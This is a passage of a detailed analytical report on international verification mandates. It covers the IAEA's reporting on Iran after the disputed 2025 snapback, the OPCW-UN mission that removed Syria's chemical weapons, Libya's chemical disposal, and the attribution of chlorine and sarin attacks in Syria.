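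- They had not gone through the deal's own procedure for settling disputes. Russia says the Joint Commission, where the participants met, never decided to start it, and Iran says the E3 never exhausted it.
- The notification of 28 August was therefore void. Since nothing had come back by 18 October 2025, every provision of resolution 2231 ended that day under paragraph 8, and with it the Council's consideration of Iran's nuclear programme.

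The E3 reply that paragraph 11 sets the conditions and that they met them. They had started the dispute procedure on 14 January 2020, and the deal's coordinator confirmed this the same day. The Council adopted no resolution within the 30 days, so the six resolutions returned. France added at a Council meeting in July 2026 that the return of the old resolutions also prolonged resolution 2231 itself.

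The wording favours the E3. Paragraph 11 depends on what a participant "believes" and does not require the Joint Commission to agree. The objection about procedure has some basis, because a complaining state is expected under the deal to describe its efforts to exhaust the dispute procedure, but the E3 had an answer to it. The objection about their own conduct is harder to dismiss. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice accepted the similar principle that a party which does not fulfil its obligations cannot keep the rights it claims from the same relationship. The E3 had kept some sanctions that the deal required them to lift in October 2023. They justified this by Iran's earlier breaches, which Iran attributed to the American withdrawal and Europe's failure to make up for it. A court might have to decide who broke the deal first, but no court has the case, and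 the Council cannot settle it by a new decision because either side could veto one.

Snapback also makes the mandate hard to end, because the six resolutions have no expiry date. If they are in force, the Council has to vote to lift them, and France, the United Kingdom or the United States could veto that.

### The Board's new instruction

On 24 October 2025 the ambassadors of China, Iran and Russia in Vienna told Grossi in a letter that his mandate to report under resolution 2231 had lapsed. They called GOV/2015/72 "the sole guidance that the IAEA Secretariat is bound by in this matter" and said that, under its paragraph 14, the item had automatically dropped off the Board's agenda. *Letter dated 30 October 2025 from the Permanent Representatives* (Fu, Iravani and Nebenzia, 2025) passed the text on to the Council.

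They were right about the agenda, whether or not snapback was valid, because the Board's ten-year period had ended and its resolution made no exception for the return of the Council's resolutions.

The secretariat evidently read the text the same way. The Russian Federation (2025) told the Board on 19 November that the secretariat had removed the item after 18 October, as the 2015 resolution required. Grossi's report of 12 November, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), covered only the safeguards agreement. He covered the JCPOA up to 18 October in a separate information document of the same date.

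By then the UN Secretariat had considered the six resolutions back in force for more than six weeks. The resolutions included requests for reports from the Director General. Grossi could have argued that the relationship agreement obliged him to resume those reports at once, but he did not resume them until the Board told him to.

On 20 November 2025 the Board adopted resolution GOV/2025/71, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), which France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States had proposed. Nineteen governors voted in favour, China, Niger and Russia voted against, and twelve abstained (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). In the preamble the Board noted that the six Security Council resolutions applied again from 28 September and that their requests to the agency "have also been reinstated". It then asked Grossi to "implement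 and report on" their provisions before each quarterly meeting, "consistent with past practice", and to send the reports to the Council at the same time. The reports were to cover the location, quantity and enrichment level of Iran's uranium and the number of its centrifuges.

The Board also restored an agenda item on the safeguards agreement and the "relevant provisions" of Council resolutions, much like the heading the agency used before 2016. Unlike in 2015, the Board set no end date and did not mention money. A majority of the Board can remove the item at any time, but the Council's requests to the agency would remain as long as the six resolutions stand.

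Russia objected that the resolution would put the agency in "an awkward position". It argued that the Council had based its resolutions of 2006 to 2010 on earlier Board demands, all of which Iran had since satisfied, so Grossi would have nothing to report on. The Board did end its old resolutions in 2016, and snapback restored only the Council's. But ending a demand for the sake of a deal does not amount to finding that Iran had met it. Resolution 1737 also orders Iran to suspend enrichment, and that order does not depend on any Board resolution.

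The Board's vote settled what the agency's staff would do. China, Iran and Russia had themselves told Grossi that a Board resolution was what bound his secretariat, and he now had a new one. Iran's obligations still depended on whether snapback was valid. If it was invalid, Iran had no duty to stop enriching, and the votes of nineteen governors could not create one. The agency could then demand of Iran only what the safeguards agreement provides.

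### Reports on a disputed mandate

The dispute over the mandate coincided with a war, which kept inspectors out more than any legal argument did. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks started and decided by the end of the month to withdraw its inspectors. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi maintained that Iran could not suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances, and on 9 September he and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. In October and November the agency made ten visits to facilities that had not been bombed.

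Iran terminated the Cairo agreement on the day the Board adopted GOV/2025/71. Araghchi said the resolution had disrupted cooperation. It is hard to tell how much the termination hindered inspectors, because Iran had already called the agreement void and, by Davenport's account, had taken no steps to carry it out. Iran continued to admit inspectors to some undamaged facilities over the winter.

Grossi sent his first report under the new instruction on 27 February 2026. By then inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once since the attacks of June 2025, except a power plant in early construction that held no nuclear material. Iran had not let them visit any of the damaged ones. The agency estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent. The agency no longer knew where this material was. It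 had never visited a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and did not know the plant's exact location.

The United States and Israel attacked again the next day, and the IAEA again halted its inspections. By the time of its June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), inspectors had returned only once, to the Bushehr power plant on 1–3 June.

Both reports treated duties under the safeguards agreement separately from those under the Council's resolutions. In June the agency wrote that, except at Bushehr, it had been unable to fulfil its own obligations under the safeguards agreement. It wrote separately that it could not verify whether Iran had suspended the work covered by the resolutions. It described Iran's failure to implement modified Code 3.1 as contrary to both the agreement and the resolutions, but for the Additional Protocol it cited only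 the resolutions. A government that considers the six resolutions no longer in force can therefore reject the findings that rest only on them and accept the rest of the report.

Grossi was less careful about the dispute over snapback itself. In February he quoted the Board's statements about the return of the resolutions and cited a letter in which Iran said it considered any measure based on snapback "null and void". But he also wrote, without attributing this to the Board, that Iran "is required to suspend" enrichment under the resolutions. In June he summarised the same letter without its objection to snapback. He was following past practice, as the Board had asked, but no Board member had previously claimed that the resolutions no longer existed.

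The agency did not gain access to any building by reporting on the six resolutions. Iran did not recognise them and allowed inspections only under its safeguards agreement. The reporting gave the Council regular official statements that nobody could tell whether Iran had obeyed it.

Council members also disagreed about whether the Council could discuss those statements. On 10 July 2026 Russia and China tried to stop a meeting on resolution 2231, arguing that the item had left the Council's agenda the previous October. Eleven members voted to hold the meeting, two voted against and two abstained, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*. Because the vote was procedural, Russia and China could not veto the meeting, though they could still veto any new measure against Iran.

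### The finding of June 2025 and the report of September 2026

The Board had meanwhile left another matter open for more than a year. On 12 June 2025 it found, by nineteen votes to three with eleven abstentions (AFP, *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'*, 2025), that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. The finding concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material at several undeclared sites where inspectors had found traces of uranium.

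In resolution GOV/2026/40, adopted on 10 June 2026, the Board dates its finding on Iran to 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing started, and ties it to the undeclared sites. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) instead puts the finding in June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to admit inspectors after the strikes. That account would support Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, who is quoted in IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) as arguing that the supposed violations resulted from the attacks. The attacks may explain why inspectors could not get into the damaged plants afterwards, but they cannot explain the six years of unanswered questions before them.

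Under Article XII.C of the Statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance to the Council. It reported Iraq in 1991 and North Korea in 1993 at the same time as it found them non-compliant. It reported Iran a little over four months after the finding in 2005–06, and nearly fifteen months after the finding in 2025–26. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by the four sponsors, describes how the Board put off its "mandatory obligation" in June, September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026, each time to give Iran another chance.

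The Board adopted its June 2026 resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (IAEA, 2026), by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. In it, the Board regretted that Iran had done nothing in twelve months to remedy its non-compliance, and said it was ready to decide the "timing and content" of the report to the Council.

On 9 September 2026, the IAEA Board passed a resolution reporting Iran to the Security Council. The vote was 23 to 3, with China, Niger and Russia against and 8 abstentions, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The Board asked Grossi to send the new resolution and the earlier ones to all the agency's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

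The Board's referral does not depend on snapback. The Board's duty to report comes from the agency's Statute and its finding from the safeguards agreement, so the referral would stand even if resolution 2231 and everything connected with it had ended in October 2025. China, Iran and Russia told the Board that the referral "lacks a legal basis". Their statement, reproduced in *China Iran and Russia Joint Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026) by Iran's Mission to the UN in Vienna, sets out a legal argument against Grossi's reports on the six resolutions. But its main objections to the referral are that the finding was "politically motivated and far-fetched" and that the step would make matters worse.

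The Board's 2026 report to the Council has had few practical consequences so far. In 2006 Russia and China voted in the Board to report Iran, and the Council then adopted its six resolutions. In 2026 both voted against reporting Iran, and either can veto any resolution proposed in the Council.

Grossi's next report went to the Board and the Council on 13 November, and the Iranian news site Tabnak published it in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*. It still cites GOV/2025/71 as its basis. The agency again could not verify the uranium stockpile or say whether Iran was enriching. When the Board met on 18 November, Grossi called for "gradual, technical steps" that would let inspectors return, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). The same article says the latest inspection took place on 12–15 September,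 again at Bushehr. Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* reports that the three countries replied that full verification could resume only after the attacks had stopped and Iran had credible assurances against new ones. Neither the JNS article nor the Al-Manar article mentions a new Board resolution on Iran or any response by the Council to the September report.

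The agency's next task in Iran may come from outside the Council. In a memorandum of 17 June 2026, which Pakistan and Qatar helped to broker, the United States and Iran provided for Iran to dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. Within weeks, France accused Iran of violating the memorandum. Iran made the same accusation against the United States. If the two governments revive it, the agency will carry out a task that two states designed, much as it did after the Agreed Framework with North Korea.

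### Has the agency become political?

The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* reports that Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, called the September resolution a "political tool" that had destroyed confidence in the IAEA's independence. An Iranian statement in Iran Daily's *Iran vows to protect own rights against ‘flawed’ IAEA resolution* goes further, describing the agency as "instrumentalized by warmongers". The usual answer is that Grossi and his staff did what their Board told them to. The criticism and the answer can both be true, because "the agency" means both a Board of governments and a secretariat.

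The Board is political in that its member governments vote for their own reasons. The United States sponsored resolutions against Iran while at war with it. Neither GOV/2025/71 nor GOV/2026/40 mentions the attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities, although those attacks are the main reason inspectors could not see the damaged ones. The sponsors also admit that they held back a mandatory report for over a year in the hope of changing Iran's behaviour. That may have been sensible diplomacy, but it treated a legal duty as a bargaining counter. None of this breaks the Statute, which leaves such decisions to the governors and requires only a majority.

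Iran has a weaker case against the secretariat. The secretariat let the old agenda item lapse when the Board's ten-year period ended, which suited Iran, Russia and China. It started reporting on the six resolutions only after the Board had voted. Its reports, unlike the Board's resolutions, describe the attacks at length and quote Iran's reasons for refusing access. On 13 June 2025, Grossi reminded the Board that the IAEA's General Conference had declared armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities a violation of the UN Charter. Russia complained that he never clearly condemned the United States and Israel. The complaint has some merit, but a Director General who condemned two member states by name would have been taking a political position too.

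Iran's most serious accusation is that the agency helped to bring on the attacks. The joint statement of September 2026 says that the finding of non-compliance "paved the way" for them, and Al-Manar, a Lebanese channel close to Iran's ally Hezbollah, adds that IAEA warnings came before each round. The Board voted on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked, and Grossi's report is dated 27 February 2026, the day before the second war began. But Israel could hardly have prepared an air campaign overnight in response to the vote. The February report was routine, due before the Board's March meeting, and in it Grossi wrote that the United States and Iran were holding talks whose success would help inspections. Governments that wanted to attack could use the agency's findings to justify themselves, as they could have used the Board's finding against Iraq in 1991. The agency could avoid that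 risk only by making no findings of non-compliance.

Grossi's wording on snapback did leave him open to criticism. He could not simply refuse the Board's instruction, because that would have put him on the side of the three governments that had voted against it. But he could have followed the instruction and added that the agency took no view on whether the six resolutions were in force.

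## Syria, 2013–2014: the joint mission of the OPCW and the United Nations

On 21 August 2013, during Syria's civil war, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. The United States blamed the Syrian government and came close to bombing Syria. Five weeks later, Syria had promised to give up its chemical weapons, and the OPCW had the job of supervising their destruction while the war continued.

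The OPCW's governing body voted on the task first and the Security Council then endorsed its decision, the reverse of the order in Iraq.

### Two votes in one evening

The plan grew out of a remark at a press briefing on 9 September. Horner recounts in *Plan Set to Rid Syria of Chemical Arms* that someone asked the US Secretary of State, John Kerry, whether Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could do anything to prevent an attack. Kerry replied that Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but was not about to do so. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, took up the idea at once. He and Kerry agreed on a framework in Geneva on 14 September, and that day Syria deposited the papers for joining the Chemical Weapons Convention.

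Churkin and Power (2013) sent the text of the framework to the UN on behalf of Russia and the United States in *Letter dated 19 September 2013 from the Permanent Representatives*. Under the framework, the two governments would first draft a decision for the OPCW's Executive Council, then work for a Security Council resolution that "reinforces" that decision. An annex listed ten principles for the OPCW decision, including the treaty articles it should rest on and the dates it should set.

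The Executive Council met in The Hague late on 27 September. After what an OPCW spokesman called a "last-moment unexpected delay" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Chemical watchdog adopts Syrian disarmament plan*), it adopted its decision, EC-M-33/DEC.1, at 12.38 a.m., when it was still 6.38 p.m. on the 27th in New York. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon forwarded the text to the Security Council, which met at 8.15 p.m. and unanimously adopted resolution 2118 within an hour and a half.

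Because the OPCW adopted its decision before the Security Council acted, the inspectors received their instructions from their own organisation, as the Convention requires. The decision, *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), instructed the secretariat to start inspections by 1 October, visit every site on Syria's list within 30 days and report monthly. In resolution 2118, the Security Council endorsed the decision and ordered Syria to comply with it. It asked the OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, only to cooperate with the UN and to report.

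Syria did not become a member of the OPCW until 14 October. It had promised to apply the Convention at once, but the OPCW's Executive Council has no general power over states outside the Convention. The Security Council filled this gap in paragraph 6 of its resolution, which made the whole OPCW decision binding on Syria as a member of the UN. That obligation would have survived even if Syria had later left the Convention, as North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

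Governments disagreed about how much force the resolution had. In the debate after the vote, as summarised in the United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria’s Chemical Weapons* (2013), Lavrov said that the Council had not acted under Chapter VII and had authorised no coercive measures, while Kerry called the resolution legally binding. Both were right, because the Council cited Article 25 of the Charter, which makes its decisions binding and does not mention Chapter VII. The Council also decided "to impose measures under Chapter VII" if Syria disobeyed, but it did not specify the measures, so any penalty would need another vote, which Russia could veto.

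The OPCW's Executive Council adopted the decision less than two weeks after the Geneva agreement, and the text closely follows the framework's annex, including its deadlines. One could argue that the members only approved what Washington and Moscow had already settled. But Horner notes that the Council's 41 members generally act by consensus, so a determined objector could have made adoption harder.

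The two governments had suggested in the framework that the work would benefit from experts from the Security Council's five permanent members. Neither the decision nor the resolution reserves a place for them. The Executive Council instead authorised the secretariat to hire short-term inspectors and bring back former ones.

### What changed in the treaty's ordinary rules

Some of the special rules for Syria only made the Convention's procedures faster, while others went beyond them.

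| Subject | Ordinary rule | Rule for Syria |
|---|---|---|
| Start of obligations | 30 days after a state deposits its accession | At once, because Syria applied the Convention provisionally |
| Declaration of weapons | Within 30 days of membership taking effect | A detailed list by 4 October 2013 and the full declaration by 27 October |
| Destruction | Within ten years of the Convention's entry into force for the original members; "as soon as possible" for states joining after 2007 | Production equipment by 1 November 2013 and everything else by mid-2014 |
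| Undeclared sites | Another member must demand a special "challenge inspection" | Inspectors may enter any site in the country |
| Place of destruction | The owner destroys its weapons and may not transfer them | Most of the chemicals leave the country |

The short deadlines had a clear basis in Articles IV and V of the treaty, under which the Executive Council decides the order of destruction and the verification procedures for any state that joins after 2007.

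Access to undeclared sites was a larger change. A government that suspects another member of the Convention can demand a challenge inspection, but by 2013 none had done so. In Syria, the secretariat had to inspect any site that a member state identified as part of the weapons programme, unless the Director-General considered the visit unwarranted or consultations resolved the matter. In Iraq, UNSCOM had decided which undeclared sites to inspect.

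The Security Council added some powers that the OPCW's members had not provided. Under resolution 2118, Syria had to let inspectors speak to any individual whom the OPCW had grounds to consider important. The Council also ordered "all parties in Syria", including the armed opposition, to cooperate, whereas the Convention's obligations apply to states.

Removing the chemicals from Syria raised the hardest legal problem. Article I of the Convention forbids members to acquire chemical weapons or transfer them to anyone. Jean Pascal Zanders, a disarmament researcher, told Horner that this "raises a big challenge", since every neighbour of Syria except Israel had joined the Convention. Russia also seemed unwilling. Although the framework mentions removal several times, a Russian official wrote to Horner on 29 September that the two sides had considered and discarded the option.

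The authority to remove chemical weapons from Syria came from paragraph 10 of Security Council resolution 2118, which authorised states to "acquire, control, transport, transfer and destroy" chemical weapons that the OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, identified. The OPCW Executive Council's decision EC-M-33/DEC.1 does not mention removal. In October Syria itself argued that it could meet the deadlines only if the destruction took place abroad. On 5 November Üzümcü identified the chemicals that could leave the country, and the Executive Council approved their removal ten days later.

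The OPCW's *Detailed Requirements for the Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) cites paragraph 10 as the basis for that approval. It also provides that Syria remains the owner of the chemicals until they are destroyed, and that the countries that carry or destroy them do not take on the duties the treaty would otherwise give them as states possessing chemical weapons. The Executive Council could shorten deadlines by itself, but it probably could not have set aside Article I, so on this point the agency needed the Security Council's authority as much as Syria's consent.

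Both decisions state that they create no precedent. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Thirty-Third Meeting of the Executive Council* (2013), the organisation's members said the same about inviting Syria to the September meeting before it had joined.

### One coordinator and two heads

The first inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, before anyone had settled how the OPCW and the UN would work together. Nineteen people came from the OPCW and sixteen from the UN, mostly logistics and security staff. Two mortar shells had landed near their hotel a few hours earlier. On 6 October, as OPCW experts watched, Syrian workers began cutting up missile warheads, aerial bombs and filling equipment with torches and angle grinders.

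The next day, in the United Nations' *Letter dated 7 October 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013), Ban proposed a Joint Mission of about 100 people, with an operations base in Damascus and a support base in Cyprus. The Security Council authorised it by letter on 11 October, and the mission formally began work on 16 October.

Sigrid Kaag of the Netherlands led the mission as Special Coordinator and reported to both Ban and Üzümcü. Ban chose her in consultation with Üzümcü, and the members of the Security Council only took note of his choice. Ban's letter contained no rule for what she should do if her two superiors disagreed.

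The OPCW was the "lead technical agency". It dealt with the Syrian government on verification, carried out the inspections and confirmed what the Syrians had destroyed. The UN handled security, logistics, communications, administration and contacts with the opposition groups. Syria remained responsible for destroying the weapons, which neither organisation had a mandate to do. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon warned the Council that the mission would fail without the Syrian authorities' genuine commitment.

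OPCW staff therefore depended on another body for vehicles and protection, as the IAEA's inspectors had in Iraq. They worked under the UN's security system, which presumably gave UN officials a say in where it was safe to go. But the UN did not choose the sites or judge the results. *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria* (Trapp 2015), a review that the OPCW commissioned from an outside consultant, describes how Üzümcü ran his side of the work through a small Core Group in The Hague, which spoke to the inspectors by telephone every day. The inspectors thus still took their instructions from their own Director-General, although a UN official headed the mission.

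The Security Council created no inspection body of its own for the disarmament work, though some commentators had expected it to take more control. *Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons*, a commentary published on Zanders's research site, The Trench, suggested that one passage of the Geneva agreement might point to an "UNSCOM-like mechanism".

Üzümcü submitted a monthly report to the Executive Council. The same report went to the Security Council through Ban, who added information on the UN's activities. The first report is dated 25 October 2013 and reached the Security Council three days later.

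A breach could also reach the Security Council in two ways. If Üzümcü told the Executive Council that Syria was causing delays or not cooperating, the Executive Council had to meet within 24 hours and consider whether to refer the matter to the Security Council. In resolution 2118, the Security Council also asked him and Ban to report non-compliance to it directly, "in a coordinated manner". The OPCW's members therefore could not have kept a breach from the Security Council by declining to refer it.

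### From twelve storage sites to the sea

Syria met the early deadlines. It delivered its full declaration on 23 October, four days early. On 1 November it finished disabling its declared equipment for producing chemical agents and loading them into weapons, though it still had the chemicals.

Ban had expected about 1,000 tonnes of chemicals, but the OPCW later put the declared stockpile at about 1,300 tonnes. Syria had to bring most of it from twelve storage sites to the port of Latakia, across a country at war. Russia, the United States and China were to provide the packaging and transport equipment, and Danish and Norwegian cargo ships collected the chemicals.

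The mission missed most of its deadlines for removing the chemicals from Syria. Mustard agent and the main ingredients of nerve agents were due to leave by 31 December 2013, and the remaining chemicals, apart from some that Syria would destroy itself, by 5 February 2014. The first load reached Latakia only on 7 January. In February Syria proposed to finish at the end of May. The OPCW's planning group responded with a plan to finish by the end of March, and Syria then offered 13 April. By 27 March just under half of the chemicals had left. The share rose to 92 per cent within a month, but fighting then cut off the last site, and the final shipment did not sail until 23 June.

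The most dangerous chemicals went through the Italian port of Gioia Tauro to the *Cape Ray*, an American ship with equipment to neutralise them at sea. The crew worked from 9 July until 18 August, according to Trapp, but the OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *OPCW Background* gives the end date as 20 August. Plants in Britain, Finland, Germany and the United States dealt with most of the other chemicals and the waste from the ship. By 24 September, 97.6 per cent of the declared stockpile had been destroyed. A little hydrogen fluoride, an industrial chemical also used to make sarin, still awaited destruction in December 2015.

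Destroying Syria's chemical weapons production facilities took longer than eliminating the chemicals. Syria had originally declared 26 facilities and had to destroy them all by 15 March 2014. By July it had destroyed 14, leaving seven aircraft hangars and five underground structures. The Executive Council could not simply impose a method for destroying them. In June it encouraged "the States Parties concerned" to reach an agreement, and Russian, American and Syrian officials then met OPCW staff in Moscow to discuss it. Russia and the United States were still negotiating the details of the decision they had drafted nine months earlier. The Executive Council approved a plan on 24 July, and the work was nearly complete at the end of 2015.

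The Joint Mission closed on 30 September 2014 with those twelve facilities still standing. Ban announced the closure in a letter to the Security Council after consulting Üzümcü. The closure did not require a vote. The OPCW stayed in Syria, with logistical help from the United Nations Office for Project Services (UNOPS), which manages projects for other agencies. Resolution 2118 had no end date, so closing the mission did not release Syria from its obligations or the OPCW from its duty to report monthly.

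### What worked and what strained the agency

Trapp judges the mission a success, and the removal of Syria's declared arsenal during a war supports that judgment. However, his evidence comes mostly from the OPCW. He drew on written answers from 54 people and interviews with 33, all current or former OPCW staff, and the secretariat commented on his report before he finished it. UN officials and Syrians might have described events differently.

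Trapp gives much of the credit to a few people who were willing to improvise. Everyone who went to Syria had volunteered. The Core Group ignored the usual hierarchy and could decide quickly, though he warns that such a group may come to care more about staying united than about solving problems. The OPCW had worked with the UN on an investigation of alleged chemical attacks in Syria earlier in 2013, so many of the officials involved already knew one another.

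Inspectors normally watch an entire destruction operation, but in Syria they sometimes had to rely on remote monitoring and recorded data. Where fighting kept them away from a site, they used tamper-proof video cameras that recorded their position by GPS. At Latakia, they screened a random selection of chemicals with a portable instrument and left the full laboratory checks until the cargo was abroad. Trapp is confident that nobody diverted any of the chemicals Syria had declared along the way.

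The legal basis remained somewhat unclear. According to Trapp, people at the OPCW asked whether they were applying the Convention in special circumstances or acting mainly on the decisions of the Executive Council and the Security Council. He concludes that political support was steady enough to prevent a legal challenge. If Russia or the United States had turned against the mission halfway through, the question might have mattered a great deal. The OPCW, the UN and Syria did not sign the agreement on the mission's legal status until 5 February 2014, four months after the first inspectors arrived.

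Relations with the UN were good in the field but less smooth elsewhere. UN and OPCW staff on the same mission worked under different terms. The two organisations also dealt with the press differently, which at times made it hard to show what the OPCW itself had done. The OPCW's strict confidentiality rules kept information from colleagues who needed it, including some at its own headquarters.

The OPCW and the United Nations each paid for their own staff and tasks, and each set up a trust fund for donations. Thirty states and the European Union gave money to the OPCW's funds for Syria, and by September 2015 the fund for destruction had received just over €50 million. Up to €25 million of the OPCW's money went to UNOPS for destroying the last facilities and supporting the inspectors. These sums exclude the ships, escorts and destruction plants that governments provided free of charge.

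Donations came with many conditions on how the OPCW could spend and account for them. When the Executive Council let Üzümcü use the fund for the hangars and tunnels, it required him to consult closely with the donors first. Without the donors, the task would have been far beyond the agency's means. The contracts for commercial destruction alone were worth twice its normal annual spending on purchases. Some of the work in Syria was in neither the regular budget nor the trust funds, so the OPCW had to pay for it from its general fund. Trapp recommends that members who assign extra work over a long period also provide extra money.

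The OPCW's routine work suffered too. The secretariat delayed or cancelled activities because Syria came first, and hired temporary inspectors to fill some of the gaps. At the end of 2015, after more than two years of this, Trapp found signs of "attrition and mission fatigue".

### What Syria had left out

When the last shipment sailed in June 2014, the Joint Mission announced that 100 per cent of Syria's declared chemical weapons material had left the country or been destroyed. By then Syria had changed its declaration several times. In November 2013 it raised the number of munitions to about 1,260 and added details of chemicals and equipment it had received since 1982. It made further amendments in March and April 2014. In June OPCW experts found sarin in two items that Syria described as abandoned chemical weapons. In July Syria declared a plant for making ricin, a poison from castor beans,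 at Al-Maliha, which the government no longer controlled.

In April 2014 the OPCW sent a group of specialists to go through the declaration with Syrian officials. This became the Declaration Assessment Team, which visited sites, took samples and interviewed leading figures from the weapons programme. It had made twelve visits by November 2015. Trapp concedes that this work should ideally have begun at the start, but says that removing the chemicals had to come first. This order suited the deadlines chosen by the United States and Russia, which measured progress by the destruction of what Syria had declared.

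At Syria's request, some members of the first OPCW team had advised officials on preparing the declaration that the agency was also checking. Such help is normal for a new member of the Convention, and Trapp would like the OPCW to offer more of it. Giving it is more awkward when the state may be hiding something, because the OPCW is then both adviser and investigator.

The doubts grew over the following decade. By 2024 the team had raised 26 issues with Syria and resolved only seven, and the OPCW regularly reported that it could not consider the declaration accurate and complete. After Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 undeclared sites might have been involved in the programme. The inspectors had had the right to enter any site in Syria since September 2013, but they could use it only if they knew where to look or a government was willing to tell them.

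### Libya, 2016

The OPCW and the Security Council made their decisions in the same order for Libya less than three years later. Libya had belonged to the Convention since 2004 and had already destroyed its chemical weapons, but it still held about 500 tonnes of chemicals for making them. With armed groups fighting over the country, its government asked for help in disposing of the chemicals. The OPCW's Executive Council approved a request for a new destruction plan on 20 July 2016. Two days later the Security Council endorsed that decision in resolution 2298, this time expressly under Chapter VII. The resolution authorised states to transport and destroy the chemicals, using almost the same wording as for Syria.

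Libya was a willing member with a known stockpile, so the OPCW needed neither a joint mission nor special inspection rights. A Danish-led operation shipped the chemicals out at the end of August, and a German plant finished destroying them in January 2018.

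## Syria, 2015 onward: naming those who used chemical weapons

In April 2014, while Syria was still handing over the chemicals it had declared under resolution 2118, people in rebel-held villages in the north-west reported that helicopters were dropping barrels of chlorine. Chlorine has many lawful uses, such as purifying water, so a state need not declare its ordinary stocks. Using it to harm people, however, breaks the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW had to find out whether the reports were true, and governments had to decide who, if anyone, should name the attacker.

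### Two questions, two bodies

Üzümcü, the OPCW's Director-General, set up a Fact-Finding Mission that month. He did not need a vote of the Executive Council, but he agreed the mission's terms with the Syrian government in an exchange of letters. The International Peace Institute notes that the mission had no mandate for attribution, which means determining who used a prohibited weapon. By the end of 2014, the mission had concluded with "a high degree of confidence" that chlorine had been used as a weapon in three villages. Many of the mission's witnesses had heard helicopters, which only the government flew.

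The Convention did provide a way to investigate who was responsible. Under Article IX, a member can demand a challenge inspection over an alleged attack to investigate whether the accused state used chemical weapons, though three-quarters of the Executive Council can block the request. No member had made one by November 2017, according to the International Peace Institute. This may be because a government would have had to accuse Syria formally and then rely on Syria to let the inspectors in.

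Governments instead took the question of who was responsible to the Security Council. In resolution 2118 the Council had threatened measures under Chapter VII if anyone used chemical weapons in Syria, and it could not decide whom to act against without knowing who had used them. The suspects included armed groups, which the Convention does not bind, but the Council could order them to cooperate. A Council mandate with an end date presumably also suited the permanent members, since each could later block its renewal. On 7 August 2015 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2235, which created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism for one year. The Council later extended the mandate to November 2017.

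The Mechanism could examine an attack only after the Fact-Finding Mission had found that it involved, or probably involved, chemicals used as weapons. The mission then had to give the Mechanism access to its files, including medical records and interview recordings. The OPCW released staff to the UN for the investigation. A panel of three drew the conclusions and reported to the Council. The Mechanism gathered its own evidence too, but when the mission had received a soil sample from someone else instead of collecting it, doubt remained about where the sample had been.

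Between August 2016 and October 2017, the panel attributed four attacks to the Syrian government and two to the armed group Islamic State.

In November 2016 the OPCW's Executive Council responded to the Mechanism's first findings by ordering inspections at the sites the Mechanism had identified, and twice-yearly inspections at Barzah and Jamrayah, two facilities of Syria's military research centre. The decision passed with 28 votes, the minimum needed. It achieved little at the identified sites. *Letter dated 26 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (Guterres, 2024) forwarded to the Security Council a report by the OPCW's Director-General, which shows that the secretariat was still assessing whether conditions allowed the visits. Inspectors did get into Barzah, where a sample from 2018 contained a chemical that Syria had still not satisfactorily explained in 2024.

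The Security Council had created the Mechanism, but in February 2017 Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution that would have imposed sanctions over the attacks.

### Khan Shaykhun and the vetoes

On 4 April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the rebel-held town of Khan Shaykhun. Three days later the United States fired missiles at Shayrat, the air base from which it said the attacking aircraft had flown. Neither the Fact-Finding Mission nor the Mechanism had yet reported on the attack. On 26 October the Mechanism's panel told the Council that it was "confident" the Syrian government was responsible.

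The panel's best evidence was that the sarin from Khan Shaykhun contained impurities that matched the main ingredient in Syria's stockpile. The OPCW had kept samples of that ingredient from the destruction work. The panel also judged that the crater fitted a bomb dropped from the air.

Russia and Syria criticized the methods behind the finding. Nobody from the Mechanism had gone to Khan Shaykhun, and the investigators who visited Shayrat took no samples there. Much of the evidence had no documented chain of custody and had come through people in rebel-held areas, whom Russia considered partisan. Hospital records also showed dozens of patients admitted before the reported time of the attack, which Russia took as a sign that rebels had staged it with a bomb on the ground.

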